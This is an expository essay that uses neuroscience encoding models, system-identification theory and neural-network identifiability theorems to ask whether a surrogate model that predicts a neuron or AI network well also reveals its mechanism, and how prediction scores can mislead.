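# Can a predictive surrogate of a neural network explain it? Lessons from neuroscience's encoding models

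## Surrogates, encoding models and the argument to be tested

A surrogate is a model fitted to reproduce the responses of another system, called the target. The target may be a neuron, a brain area or a trained AI network, and the surrogate may be anything from a one-line formula to a large network. Neuroscientists have fitted surrogates to neurons for decades, mostly calling them encoding models. Researchers who want to know how AI networks work now fit surrogates to those networks, and they must ask, as neuroscientists long have, whether a surrogate that predicts its target well also explains it.

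Suppose a bank uses a large neural network to accept or refuse loan applications. An analyst fits a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, to the network's decisions. The tree matches the network's decision on 97% of 10,000 applications held out from the fitting. It fits on an index card and tests income first, then existing debts.

She can now predict the network's answers, at least for applicants like these, but she can't yet conclude that it bases them on income and debt. Suppose she left postcodes out of the tree's inputs, and that postcodes closely track incomes in this city. A network that uses postcodes would then give nearly the same answers as one that uses incomes, and she could end up with the same tree either way. The two networks would give different answers only for a rich applicant from a poor district, and her 10,000 applications may include hardly any.

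The index card does not establish the network's mechanism, which is the parts, functions and connections that produce the behaviour in question. The 97 per cent measures prediction fidelity, which is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the target's on a stated set of inputs. She has not measured mechanistic faithfulness, which is the degree to which the surrogate produces its outputs by the same steps as the target.

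### System identification

Engineers call the analyst's activity system identification, which means building a model of a system from measurements of its inputs and outputs. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, say it requires data, a set of candidate models, a method for choosing one, and a validation procedure for gaining confidence in the choice.

Models differ in how much they rely on knowledge of a system's internals. *Maximum a Posteriori Joint State Path and Parameter Estimation* (2017) gives the usual three classes. White-box models are built from first principles and knowledge of the internals. Black-box models use a general, flexible structure to represent the relation between input and output without regard to the internals. Grey-box models mix the two approaches.

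*Nonlinear System Identification* uses the example of an electric motor, with voltage as the input and the angle of the shaft as the output. Someone who knows the resistance of the winding, the inertia of the rotor and the friction can write the equations from physics without fitting anything, and the resulting model is a white box. Someone who knows the form of the equations but not the constants has a grey box and fits the constants to data. However, measurements of voltage and angle determine only certain combinations of the physical constants, not each constant separately. Someone who knows nothing about motors can still train a neural network to predict the angle from past voltages. The network may predict very well, but none of its weights need correspond to anything in the motor.

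According to Schoukens and Ljung, industry prefers physical models and turns to black boxes when physical ones cost too much to build. They also show what goes wrong when a model is too simple for its target. They fitted a straight line to the arctangent, a curve that is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, and got a different slope for each of three kinds of input signal. Random inputs drawn from a bell curve cluster in the middle, so the line came out steep; a sine wave spends most of its time near its extremes, so the line came out flatter. The slope depends on both the target and the inputs, so a figure for prediction fidelity means little without a description of the inputs.

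### Encoding models

An encoding model is a surrogate that predicts neural responses from the stimulus. (Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, contrast it with a decoding model, which runs the other way, from brain activity to a property of the stimulus.) Nearly all encoding models fit one formula:

predicted response = f(w · φ(x))

Here x is the stimulus as a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of every pixel on a screen over the last fifth of a second. The function φ turns that list into a list of features. The weights w set how much each feature counts, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results, which gives a single number. The fixed curve f converts this number into a response, such as a firing rate, which can't fall below zero.

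The purpose of φ is easier to see in another example from *Nonlinear System Identification*, a tank of water with an electric heater in it. A linear function of the voltage fails to predict the temperature, because heating power is proportional to the square of the voltage. A linear function of the squared voltage works, so here φ(x) = x². Much of the history of encoding models is a search for a φ that lets a linear model predict neurons' responses.

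In the simplest useful version, φ leaves x unchanged and the formula becomes f(w · x). This is the linear-nonlinear model, which applies a filter w and then a fixed curve f. Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, explained how to fit it by showing the eye white noise, a flickering checkerboard in which every square takes a random intensity at every moment. With 256 squares, three colours and 15 time steps, the stimulus x already has 11,520 entries.

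The model is still simple to fit. The experimenter first averages all the stimuli that came just before a spike. This average points in the same direction as w because white noise is symmetric. Every stimulus has a mirror image across the direction of w that is equally likely to appear and gives the same value of w · x, so a neuron that obeys the model responds equally to both. Their components perpendicular to w cancel in the average, leaving only the component along w. To find f, the experimenter computes w · x for every moment of the recording, groups moments with similar values, and averages the spike counts in each group. For one cell in a macaque's retina, Chichilnisky recovered a filter that covered about 200 milliseconds, with a central spot where brightening tended to precede a spike and a weak surrounding ring of the opposite sign.

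One harmless ambiguity remains, since doubling w and halving the sensitivity of f to its input changes no prediction. A model is identifiable when the available measurements determine it up to harmless differences like this one.

The form of a linear-nonlinear model doesn't settle whether w and f stand for anything inside the target. Chichilnisky mentions a case that would justify reading the model as a mechanism, in which a cell's input currents simply add up and the nonlinearity comes from the ion channels that generate spikes. Engineers call the same form a Wiener model and can also read it physically, as a linear device with a nonlinear sensor on its output. But enough Wiener models in parallel can approximate any system whose memory of past inputs fades, and *Nonlinear System Identification* recommends such models for good results "without any physical interpretation".

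In *Complete Functional Characterization of Sensory Neurons by System Identification*, Wu, David and Gallant (2006) described neuroscientists' aim in this work as a quantitative model of how a neuron will respond to any potential stimulus. "Functional" in their title refers to the function that maps stimuli to responses. They treated finding this model as a regression problem. An experimenter fits a model on about 90 per cent of the data and tests it on the rest. The experimenter then chooses among competing models by how well they predict the reserved responses, usually preferring the simpler model in a tie, and does not have to check any of them against the neural circuit.

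Wu and colleagues also reported that linear models failed for neurons deeper in the brain, and that neuroscientists seldom used neural networks instead because the networks were so hard to interpret. Neuroscientists later became less reluctant to use them. *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, a 2014 paper on the human visual pathway, took the features φ from the activity of one layer of a deep convolutional network, which passes an image through many layers of small repeated filters. Only the weights w were fitted to brain data, using linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The regression was fitted to one person's brain-scan responses to 1,750 images and tested on 120 more.

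The next step was to fit φ to neurons as well. A digital twin is a large encoding model, usually a deep network, that researchers use in place of recorded neurons in simulated experiments. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built one for the mouse visual cortex out of four modules. One estimates what the mouse is looking at, another processes its running and pupil size, a large core computes features, and a readout combines those features linearly for each neuron. The team trained all four modules together, or "end to end", with a core shared across eight mice, on more than 900 minutes of responses to video from some 66,000 neurons. They then froze the core and fitted only the other three modules to each new mouse.

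Researchers can still use such a model to predict responses after the animal has died. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes digital twins as "differentiable surrogates" for the recorded neurons. Differentiable means that researchers can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the predicted response, which lets them search by computer for the image that should excite a given neuron most. This search is scientifically useful, and it requires only that the model predict well.

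### Surrogates of AI networks

Researchers fit three broad kinds of surrogate to AI networks. The first is a simple, readable model of the network's whole behaviour, like the analyst's decision tree. The second is another network, trained on the target's outputs to stand in for it. The third models a single component, as with a transcoder, which learns to predict the output of one or more layers from a layer's input.

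The second kind already appears in neuroscience. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* (2025) used a large "teacher" network, adapted to recordings from three macaques, to build a digital twin of V4, an area midway along the monkey's visual pathway. A compact "student" network then learned to reproduce the teacher's responses to a large collection of images, which made it a surrogate of an artificial network that was itself a surrogate of a brain. The last step fitted the student to the recordings themselves.

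### Predicting, finding the mechanism, understanding

Predicting a target's responses, recovering its mechanism, and giving a person some understanding of it are different achievements that are easily confused. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) describes a case where a model predicted responses without recovering the mechanism. Some cells in the retina respond when a regular series of flashes stops, as if to the missing flash. A deep network reproduced this, and the researchers who analysed it conjectured that the response arises where several types of bipolar cell, with different timing, converge on one output cell. Later work indicated that the key to a correctly timed response was instead an amacrine cell, a different type of neuron, whose inhibitory synapses weaken with use.

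A model can also help us understand a system without reproducing its mechanism. If a linear-nonlinear model predicts a cell's responses well, we can see from its filter what the cell prefers and work out which changes to an image won't affect it. This is useful even if the circuit behind the cell remains unknown. Conversely, an exact copy of an AI network reproduces its mechanism perfectly but is no easier for a person to understand than the original.

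Builders of digital twins often acknowledge this. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) call twins "response oracles" and say that they are not circuit-level mechanistic models. They trained eight twin designs on the same mouse recordings with the same objective, changing only the part that processes the image. Two of the designs predicted held-back responses about equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. The researchers then froze the twins and trained a linear classifier to read the orientation of a striped pattern from their internal features. The classifier was right 78 per cent of the time with one of these two twins but only 61 per cent with the other (guessing would give 12.5).

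The score the field uses to rank its models did not reveal a large internal difference between these two. This does not quite show that different mechanisms can behave identically, because two models can earn the same average score while making errors on different neurons. The score is also of some use as a guide to a model's internals, since across all eight designs better predictors tended to have more readable orientation features.

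### The argument

The suspicion that runs through these cases can be put as an argument with four premises.

1. Systems with different mechanisms can give the same responses to every input tested.
2. A surrogate is fitted and chosen only for how well it matches those responses.
3. A model explains a network only if it is right about the mechanism behind the responses; so a good match does not show that the surrogate explains the network.
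4. What holds here for brains holds for trained AI networks.

The conclusion is that a surrogate with a good match may have the mechanism right, but the match is not enough to show that it does.

Premise 1 can be assessed with mathematics and with ground-truth tests, which try a method on a system whose mechanism is already known. Schoukens and Ljung tested an electronic circuit that imitates a weight on a stiffening spring. They fitted a flexible model to its inputs and outputs, simplified it step by step, and arrived at the circuit's true structure. They then warned against generalising from this success, because a circuit with its nonlinear part in the forward path instead of the feedback loop could produce the same behaviour. The premise is only that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. How much it weakens the case for surrogates as explanations depends a good deal on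 how common such mechanisms are and which extra assumptions rule them out.

Premise 2 is a claim about what researchers do, and its weak point is the word "only". Wu and colleagues' procedure fits models to the data but also penalises those that seem implausible beforehand, and an experimenter can base that penalty on prior knowledge. Virgili and Marre want to go further and build constraints from the retina's wiring diagram into the models. The more such knowledge a surrogate contains, the less the premise applies to it.

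Measurement alone will not settle premise 3, because the premise depends on what counts as an explanation, and philosophers disagree about that. Someone who thinks a compact, accurate summary of behaviour explains that behaviour will reject premise 3 but can accept the other premises.

The evidence for premise 4 has to come from AI networks themselves. A neuroscientist with an electrode usually gets a few hours with a neuron, and part of what she records is noise that no model could predict. An engineer with a network's weights can run it on as many inputs as her computing budget allows, read every internal value, and change any part to see what follows. She could therefore check a surrogate directly against the mechanism, which the neuroscientist can seldom do. It is a separate question whether she can learn more than the neuroscientist can from a match between outputs.

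## When input-output behaviour fixes the mechanism

Two small circuits show that premise 1 can hold in a strong form, in which systems with different mechanisms give the same response to every possible input. Each circuit consists of two leaky filters. A leaky filter holds a quantity that rises with its input and drains in proportion to its level, like water in a bucket with a hole or, roughly, charge on a neuron's membrane. If x is the level and u the input, the slow filter obeys dx/dt = −x + u. The fast filter drains twice as quickly and obeys dx/dt = −2x + u.

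In the series circuit, the input feeds the slow filter, the slow filter feeds the fast one, and the fast filter's level is the output. In the parallel circuit, the input feeds both filters, and the output is the slow filter's level minus the fast filter's.

Engineers summarise a linear circuit by its transfer function. This is the ratio of output to input after a Laplace transform, which turns differentiation in time into multiplication by a variable s. The slow filter's transfer function is 1/(s+1) and the fast filter's is 1/(s+2). Transfer functions multiply in series and add or subtract in parallel, so the two circuits have:

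series: 1/((s+1)(s+2))

parallel: 1/(s+1) − 1/(s+2) = ((s+2) − (s+1))/((s+1)(s+2)) = 1/((s+1)(s+2))

The two circuits compute the same function. Both respond to a sharp pulse with e^(−t) − e^(−2t), which starts at zero, peaks at 1/4 after about 0.69 units of time, and then fades, but they produce this response differently. In the series circuit, the response starts at zero because the second filter takes time to fill. In the parallel circuit, both filters jump to 1 and cancel, and then the fast one drains first, leaving a surplus.

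No input can distinguish the two circuits, because they have the same pulse response. Any input to a linear circuit that starts at rest can be treated as a sequence of pulses, and the output is the sum of the responses to those pulses. A surrogate with the series wiring would therefore perfectly predict the output of a target with the parallel wiring, however long the experimenter kept recording.

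Silencing either filter distinguishes the series circuit from the parallel one. If the experimenter holds the fast filter's level at zero, the series circuit produces no output, because every signal has to pass through that filter, while the parallel circuit responds to a pulse with e^(−t). Silencing the slow filter also leaves the series circuit with no output, but the parallel circuit then gives a negative response, −e^(−2t).

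### How much a linear system's responses determine

The example is one case of a general result, which uses the state-space form of a linear system:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

Here x lists the levels of all the internal variables, u is the input and y the output. The matrix A sets how the levels drain and feed one another, B sets where the input enters, and C sets how the levels combine into the output. With semicolons between rows, the two circuits are:

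series: A = [−1, 0; 1, −2], B = [1; 0], C = [0, 1]

parallel: A = [−1, 0; 0, −2], B = [1; 1], C = [1, −1]

Writing x = Tz, where T is an invertible matrix, describes the same system in new coordinates z. A then becomes T⁻¹AT, B becomes T⁻¹B and C becomes CT. The lecture notes *State-Space Realization* (2008) show that this leaves the transfer function unchanged. The matrix T = [1, 0; 1, −1] turns the series circuit into the parallel one. The first level in the series circuit always equals the slow level in the parallel circuit, and the second equals the slow level minus the fast one.

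A model is minimal if no model with fewer internal variables has the same input-output behaviour. *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory* (De Schutter, 2000) gives the theorem that any two minimal models of the same linear system differ by exactly one such T. The responses therefore determine a minimal model up to the choice of T. For two filters, T consists of four numbers that can take almost any values, so a four-dimensional family of circuits produces the same hump. Some of these circuits have the fast filter first, and others have feedback loops between the filters.

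Every minimal member of the family has two internal variables and the same decay rates, 1 and 2, because a change of coordinates can't alter the rates. An experimenter who has measured only the hump can therefore still conclude that the circuit has at least two stores of memory with those rates, but she can't tell which feeds which.

The system may also contain parts that cannot be detected from its responses. Kalman showed in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) that input-output measurements identify only the part of a system that inputs can influence and outputs can reveal. One of his examples is an electrical network with a coil and a capacitor whose values balance. If the network starts from rest, the current into it always equals the voltage across it, as in a one-ohm resistor, so measuring voltage and current would not reveal either component.

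Similar results hold beyond linear systems. Kalman pointed out that E. F. Moore had proved a close parallel for finite automata, machines that move between a finite number of states. *Existence and uniqueness of minimal realizations of nonlinear systems* extends the result to a broad class of smooth nonlinear systems. In each case, input-output behaviour determines the smallest model, up to a relabelling of its states.

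Whether such a model counts as identifiable depends on which differences can be ignored. A control engineer who wants to steer the output can use whichever T is convenient, but a neuroscientist who wants to know whether one cell drives another cannot tell, because the answer depends on T. Prior knowledge of the layout can help her. Researchers who model how a drug spreads through the body often assume that its compartments form a chain or a star. Given such a layout, *Identifiability of linear compartmental models* (2017) examines whether exact measurements of inputs and outputs determine the remaining parameters. If our experimenter knew in advance that her filters were in series, she could recover both rates but not which filter came first.

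### Why nonlinearity helps

Suppose that each filter's output now passes through tanh, an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at 1 and −1. When the input is held at a constant value u until the circuits settle, the series circuit gives tanh(tanh(u)/2) and the parallel circuit gives tanh(u) − tanh(u/2). For u = 0.1, the outputs are 0.0498 and 0.0497, which are too close to distinguish with a measurement error of one per cent. For u = 4, they are 0.46 and 0.04, because both filters in the parallel circuit are nearly saturated and their outputs almost cancel. Measuring the response to a strong input is therefore enough to distinguish the two circuits.

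Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, proved a general result of this kind for recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another. Their networks obey:

x(t+1) = Dx(t) + σ(Ax(t) + Bu(t)), y(t) = Cx(t)

D is a diagonal matrix, and σ is a function such as tanh, applied to each unit separately. Under mild conditions, the input-output behaviour from rest determines all four matrices, up to reordering the units and reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit. These changes only relabel the network, so a network with n units has 2ⁿn! equivalent versions, or eight for two units and about 3.7 billion for ten.

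A change of coordinates T keeps the network in this form if σ(Tx) = Tσ(x), meaning that applying T before or after σ gives the same result. When σ is linear, this holds for every T, which is why the family of linear circuits is so large. With tanh, it holds only if T reorders the coordinates or flips their signs. Mixing coordinates breaks the equality because, for example, tanh(2 − 1) is 0.76 but tanh(2) − tanh(1) is 0.20.

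The first step of the proof also shows how outputs can reveal weights. In a network with one input and one output, the output one time step after rest is a sum of terms cᵢσ(bᵢu), one for each unit. Tanh curves of different steepness are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. So only one set of b's and c's, apart from order and sign, fits the output as u varies. Later time steps determine D and A.

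The proof requires that every unit connect directly to an output and that no two units have equal or opposite input weights. In *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, Albertini and Sontag replaced the first requirement with observability, which means that for any two different internal states, some input produces different outputs. They showed that this condition is both necessary and sufficient within their class of networks.

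Fefferman and Markel's *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* outlines a similar theorem, proved by Charles Fefferman, for layered tanh networks. The outputs for all inputs determine the number of layers, the number of units in each, and every weight and threshold, again up to order and sign. The proof treats the input as a complex number. For complex inputs, tanh has poles, which are evenly spaced points where its value goes to infinity. A first-layer unit therefore has a row of poles whose spacing gives the size of its weight. A second-layer unit has infinitely many poles clustered around each of these points, a third-layer unit's poles cluster around the second layer's, and so on. The number of levels of clustering gives the number of layers, and the strands of poles at each point give the number of units. The proof requires the exact output function, which no finite set of measurements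 can supply, so it shows only what the outputs determine in principle.

### Recovering a ReLU network from its kinks

A practical method exists for networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Two changes, permutation and scaling, never affect what such a network computes. Permutation reorders the neurons within a layer along with their weights. Scaling multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor. For example, doubling the incoming weights and bias and halving the outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged, because ReLU(2x)/2 = ReLU(x).

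Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that everything else about a network can often be recovered from its outputs. Consider a first-layer neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4). It is inactive on one side of the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 4 and active on the other, so the slope of the network's output changes where the input crosses that line. An experimenter would find this change at x₁ = 4 along the x₁ axis and at x₂ = 2 along the x₂ axis. These two points determine the line, which gives the neuron's weights and bias as 1, 2 and −4, up to a common factor. Later steps determine the factor's sign, and its size doesn't matter because of the scaling symmetry.

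With more inputs, the line becomes a hyperplane, the flat surface on which a weighted sum of the inputs is constant. In a deep network, it is hard to work out which neuron causes which kink. A first-layer neuron's boundary is flat across the whole input space, but a deeper neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, because the earlier neuron's switching changes what the deeper one receives.

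The algorithm queries the network along long random lines and locates the kinks in its output by repeated subdivision. It takes more samples around each kink, fits a hyperplane to them, and checks whether the kinks continue along that hyperplane far away. If they do, the neuron behind the kink belongs to the first layer. If not, the algorithm follows the boundary to where it bends and uses the size of each bend to calculate the weight between the two neurons involved.

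Rolnick and Körding tested this on networks with random weights and on networks trained to read handwritten digits or to memorise 1,000 random points. They recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, to very high accuracy. They sometimes could not recover a small fraction of second-layer weights. If one neuron is always off when a neuron in the next layer is on, slightly changing the weight between them has no effect on the output, so no query can determine that weight.

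Some ReLU networks have much larger ambiguities, including a close relative of the two filters. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give this identity:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Both sides are 0 for negative x, rise with x up to 1, and stay there. The left side has two neurons in series, and the right has two in parallel with one subtracted from the other. Silencing the inner neuron on the left makes the output 1 for every input, but silencing either neuron on the right doesn't. Zhang and Bölcskei also found a complete set of rewriting rules, drawn from a logic with truth values between 0 and 1. Except for certain degenerate networks, these rules can turn any ReLU network into any other that computes the same function on a bounded region.

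Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that nearly every ReLU architecture has a region of weight settings that the network's function determines up to permutation and scaling. They also constructed a region of settings with further ambiguities even though no neuron is removable. Both regions have positive volume, so neither case is an exception that any slight change to the weights would eliminate. The theorems don't show how often training ends up in either region.

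### What the theorems assume

These results limit premise 1 considerably. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) gives conditions under which two ReLU networks of the same architecture that agree on part of the input space must have the same weights, up to permutation and scaling. A surrogate that meets these conditions and predicts perfectly has therefore recovered the target's weights, up to the same changes. Ground-truth tests are needed to show whether a fitting procedure finds such a surrogate. The theorems in this section broadly assume a known family of networks, no redundant parts, exact outputs, and access to enough of the input space.

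Rolnick and Körding note that a ReLU of a weighted sum seems to describe many biological neurons well, and they hope neuroscientists will benefit from their approach. But Biswas and Fitzgerald (2020) point out in *A geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* that neurons and synapses are far more complicated than that. A circuit's responses may also depend on unrecorded neurons, chemicals that alter how cells respond, and the animal's physiological state. A ReLU network could match the recordings without having parts that correspond to any of these.

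The owner of an AI network knows exactly which family it belongs to, but her surrogate often comes from a different one. In that case, uniqueness within the network's family doesn't help. For example, the decision tree fitted to the bank's loan network has no weights, so it can't reproduce the network's weights. Most large language models are transformers, which the theorems above don't cover, and Grillo and Montúfar say that work on classifying transformers' symmetries has only recently begun.

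Redundancy is easy to produce. Fefferman and Markel mention the case of two hidden neurons with identical incoming weights and thresholds. Their outgoing weights affect the output only through their sum, so one can increase by any amount if the other decreases by the same amount. Fefferman's conditions rule this out, but they also require every weight and threshold to be non-zero. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, remark that practitioners would hardly regard a network with no zero weights or thresholds as typical. Such a network would also be atypical of a brain, where most pairs of neurons share no synapse.

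Transformers have the same ambiguity as the linear filters. Their attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, usually multiply that information by two matrices with no nonlinear function between them. Multiplying the first matrix by any invertible matrix T and the second by T⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged.

The need for exact outputs is perhaps the biggest problem for surrogates, which hardly ever match their targets perfectly. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a result showing that a nearly perfect match does not, in general, imply nearly correct weights. For networks of any depth with at least three neurons in the first hidden layer, there are sequences of functions that come ever closer to zero everywhere, while any weights that produce them grow without limit. A network with all its weights at zero would match the later functions almost perfectly, but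 its weights would be far from any that produce them.

Imperfect measurements make it even harder to infer a mechanism from input-output behaviour. Neural recordings are noisy, and many experiments measure neural activity only indirectly, through fluorescence or blood flow. Rolnick and Körding concede that a network's designer could defeat their method by adding noise to the outputs. The owner of an AI model can avoid most of this noise, but an outsider may see only sampled text, without the probabilities it was drawn from.

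Access to inputs matters as much as precision. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm chooses each query based on earlier answers. They note that recovering a network is hard in general when the inputs are drawn from a fixed distribution rather than chosen. Neuroscientists can choose their stimuli but have time for only a few, so Biswas and Fitzgerald work out what can still be learned from no more response patterns than there are synapses onto each cell.

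In Biswas and Fitzgerald's simplest case, two input neurons drive a third, ReLU neuron through weights w₁ and w₂. The third neuron fires at rate 1 when the inputs are (1, 1) and is silent when they are (1, −1). If it were linear, both weights would have to be ½. With the ReLU, the weights must still sum to 1, but w₁ − w₂ can be zero or negative, so (0, 1) and (−1, 2) also fit. The nonlinearity makes the weights harder to recover because we can't tell from a silent neuron how far below threshold it is. But every solution has w₂ of at least ½, so the second synapse must exist and be excitatory. Biswas and Fitzgerald call such connections certain synapses, and they derived a rule for finding them in larger networks.

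A language model's user can enter only words or pieces of words, so she can't vary the input gradually to look for a kink in the output. The model's owner can, by feeding arbitrary numbers into the first layer. She can also read the hidden layers, which makes recovering the weights much easier. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves that if every hidden value is visible and the activation function is one of certain smooth functions, almost any set of *n* + 1 inputs is enough to determine almost any setting of the weights, where *n* is the number of units in the widest layer. Solving a set of linear equations then gives each neuron's weights and bias.

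She has little use for that theorem, however, because she already has the weights. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give a fair reason to care about identifiability when they argue that interpreting a network's layers is more meaningful if its function determines its weights. But a digit-reading network with 784 inputs and only ten neurons in its first layer has 7,850 weights and biases there alone, and someone who recovered them all from queries would still have to work out how the network tells a 3 from an 8.

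## What a prediction score measures

Premise 2 is that researchers fit and choose a surrogate only for how well it matches the target's responses. Neuroscientists usually express that match as a single score. Two models can get the same score for quite different reasons, some of which have little to do with the brain.

### Correlation, explained variance and the noise ceiling

The most common score is the correlation, r, between predicted and recorded responses to stimuli that were not used to fit the model. It is 1 when the predictions and responses rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Correlation does not depend on scale, so predictions that are all twice as large as the responses still give r = 1.

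Explained variance takes scale into account. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, use a version for held-out data:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of a constant guess's squared errors)

R² compares the squared error of the predictions with that of a constant guess, the average response in the training data. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as the constant guess, and negative for worse ones. Suppose the average response is zero and every prediction is twice the true response. Each prediction is then off by the size of the response, and so is the constant guess, so R² is 0 even though the correlation r is 1.

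Even a perfect model can't reach r = 1 on real neurons, because a neuron responds differently each time it receives the same stimulus. Suppose each response is the sum of a signal, which depends only on the stimulus, and noise, which varies from trial to trial, and that both have variance 1. A perfect model predicts the signal exactly. Its covariance with the response is 1, since the signal is all they share. The prediction has a standard deviation of 1 and the response has one of √2, so:

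r = 1/(1 × √2) = 0.71

Kriegeskorte and Douglas define the noise ceiling as the highest accuracy achievable given the noise in the data. If signal and noise have equal variance on single trials, the highest achievable correlation is 1/√2, or 0.71, and a model that scores 0.60 has reached 85 per cent of it. If the experimenter shows each stimulus four times and averages the responses, the noise variance falls to a quarter and the ceiling rises to 1/√1.25, or 0.89. The same model would then score 0.76 with unchanged predictions. On single trials, it explains 0.60² = 36 per cent of the variance (if its predictions have the right scale). Only 50 per cent is explainable, so the same result can be reported as 72 per cent of the explainable variance or 85 per cent of the ceiling.

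Nobody observes the signal directly, so researchers estimate the ceiling from repeated trials. In the example, two single trials correlate at 0.5, so the ceiling is the square root of 0.5, or 0.71. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) applies a correction of this kind, dividing by the geometric mean of two reliabilities. Brain-Score is a public benchmark that ranks vision models by how well their features predict recordings from monkeys. According to Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, it divides by the correlation between two halves of the trials, without taking the square root. With four trials in our example, the halves correlate at 0.67, but a perfect model correlates with the average of all four at 0.89. Dividing by 0.67 would give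 that model a score of 134 per cent. Percentages of the ceiling are comparable only if researchers computed the ceiling the same way.

The ceiling also counts as noise anything that differs between repeats, including the animal's attention and movements. A model at 100 per cent has captured only the part of the response that repeats. (An AI network normally gives the same output each time it receives the same input, so fidelity scores for its surrogates seldom need this correction.)

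### The readout's share of the credit

When an encoding model takes its features φ from an already trained network, researchers fit only the weights w, separately for each neuron or voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan). This fitted linear readout adds flexibility, so a good score depends on both the features and the regression.

Suppose a neuron's response is 3a + b, where a and b are two features of an image. A model with those features predicts the response perfectly with weights 3 and 1. A model whose features are a + b and a − b does just as well with weights 2 and 1, because 2(a + b) + (a − b) = 3a + b. We can't determine from the score which pair the brain uses, if it uses either. The same ambiguity arose with the linear filters, where a change of coordinates left every output unchanged.

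Researchers usually penalise large weights, which helps a little. In ridge regression, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 3² + 1² = 10 for the first pair and 2² + 1² = 5 for the second, so the penalty is smaller for the second. But if we divide a + b and a − b by √2, their weights become 2.83 and 1.41, the sum of squares is 10 again, and the penalty no longer distinguishes the pairs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against the "feature fallacy", Diedrichsen's name for treating a model's success as evidence for its particular features. They point out that infinitely many feature sets remain equivalent even with such a penalty.

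Even a correct model of the circuit would need some flexible mapping from its units to the measurements, because an electrode array records a small sample of neurons and a voxel averages over a great many. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a range of choices, from fitting nothing and requiring the model to reproduce which stimuli evoke similar responses, to allowing any linear mixture of features. A compromise is to give each feature, or each layer, a single weight that applies to every neuron.

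*How can deep learning advance computational modeling of sensory information processing?* (Thompson, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from hearing. Engineers often summarise a sound's spectrum with numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. A linear classifier can use them to identify vowels, instruments and musical genres. If these coefficients predicted activity in some part of the brain, that part might represent the spectrum in a similar way, or it might represent genre, which a linear readout can partly recover from the coefficients. Thompson and colleagues argue that even a model that explained all the variance in that activity would not show which of the two that part represents.

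A more flexible readout doesn't necessarily improve the score. In *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025) predicted scans of people looking at photographs from the features of CLIP, a vision network. They compared a linear readout with one that differed only in having ReLUs between its layers. The two had very similar scores, close to the noise ceiling for many voxels. Yet the nonlinear readout's slopes changed more from image to image in higher visual areas than in the primary visual cortex, indicating greater nonlinearity there. Since CLIP's features are already nonlinear functions of the image, the scores alone couldn't show how nonlinear the mapping from those features to brain responses was.

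The flexibility can also mislead researchers choosing between models. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) fitted linear readouts of twenty vision models to 4.5 million human judgements of which object was the odd one out. It then simulated responses from each model and refitted all twenty models to those responses. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had generated the data.

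### Do high scores come from richer features?

A readout can do more with more varied features. Effective dimensionality measures this variety as roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along those directions, then:

effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three directions with equal variance give 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

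Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, computed the effective dimensionality of 568 layers of vision networks. They then used each layer to predict how 168 recording sites in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, responded to 3,200 images. Layers with higher effective dimensionality tended to predict better. This held among layers at the same position in the same architecture, which have the same number of units. They found similar but weaker effects in most other visual areas, and none in the monkeys' primary visual cortex.

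A model with one dimension can predict a neuron's responses only if that dimension tracks them, whereas a model with hundreds of dimensions probably has some that help. Elmoznino and Bonner's theory implies that high-dimensional networks should predict better even if the brain's own representation has few dimensions. A high score may therefore come partly from the regression having more dimensions to choose from.

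They think the effect is more than an artefact, however. They computed their scores on held-out images, so overfitting doesn't explain it. They also found it with a method that compares patterns of similarity and fits no weights. High-dimensional networks were also better at learning new object categories, so rich features may be useful to a visual system as well as to a regression.

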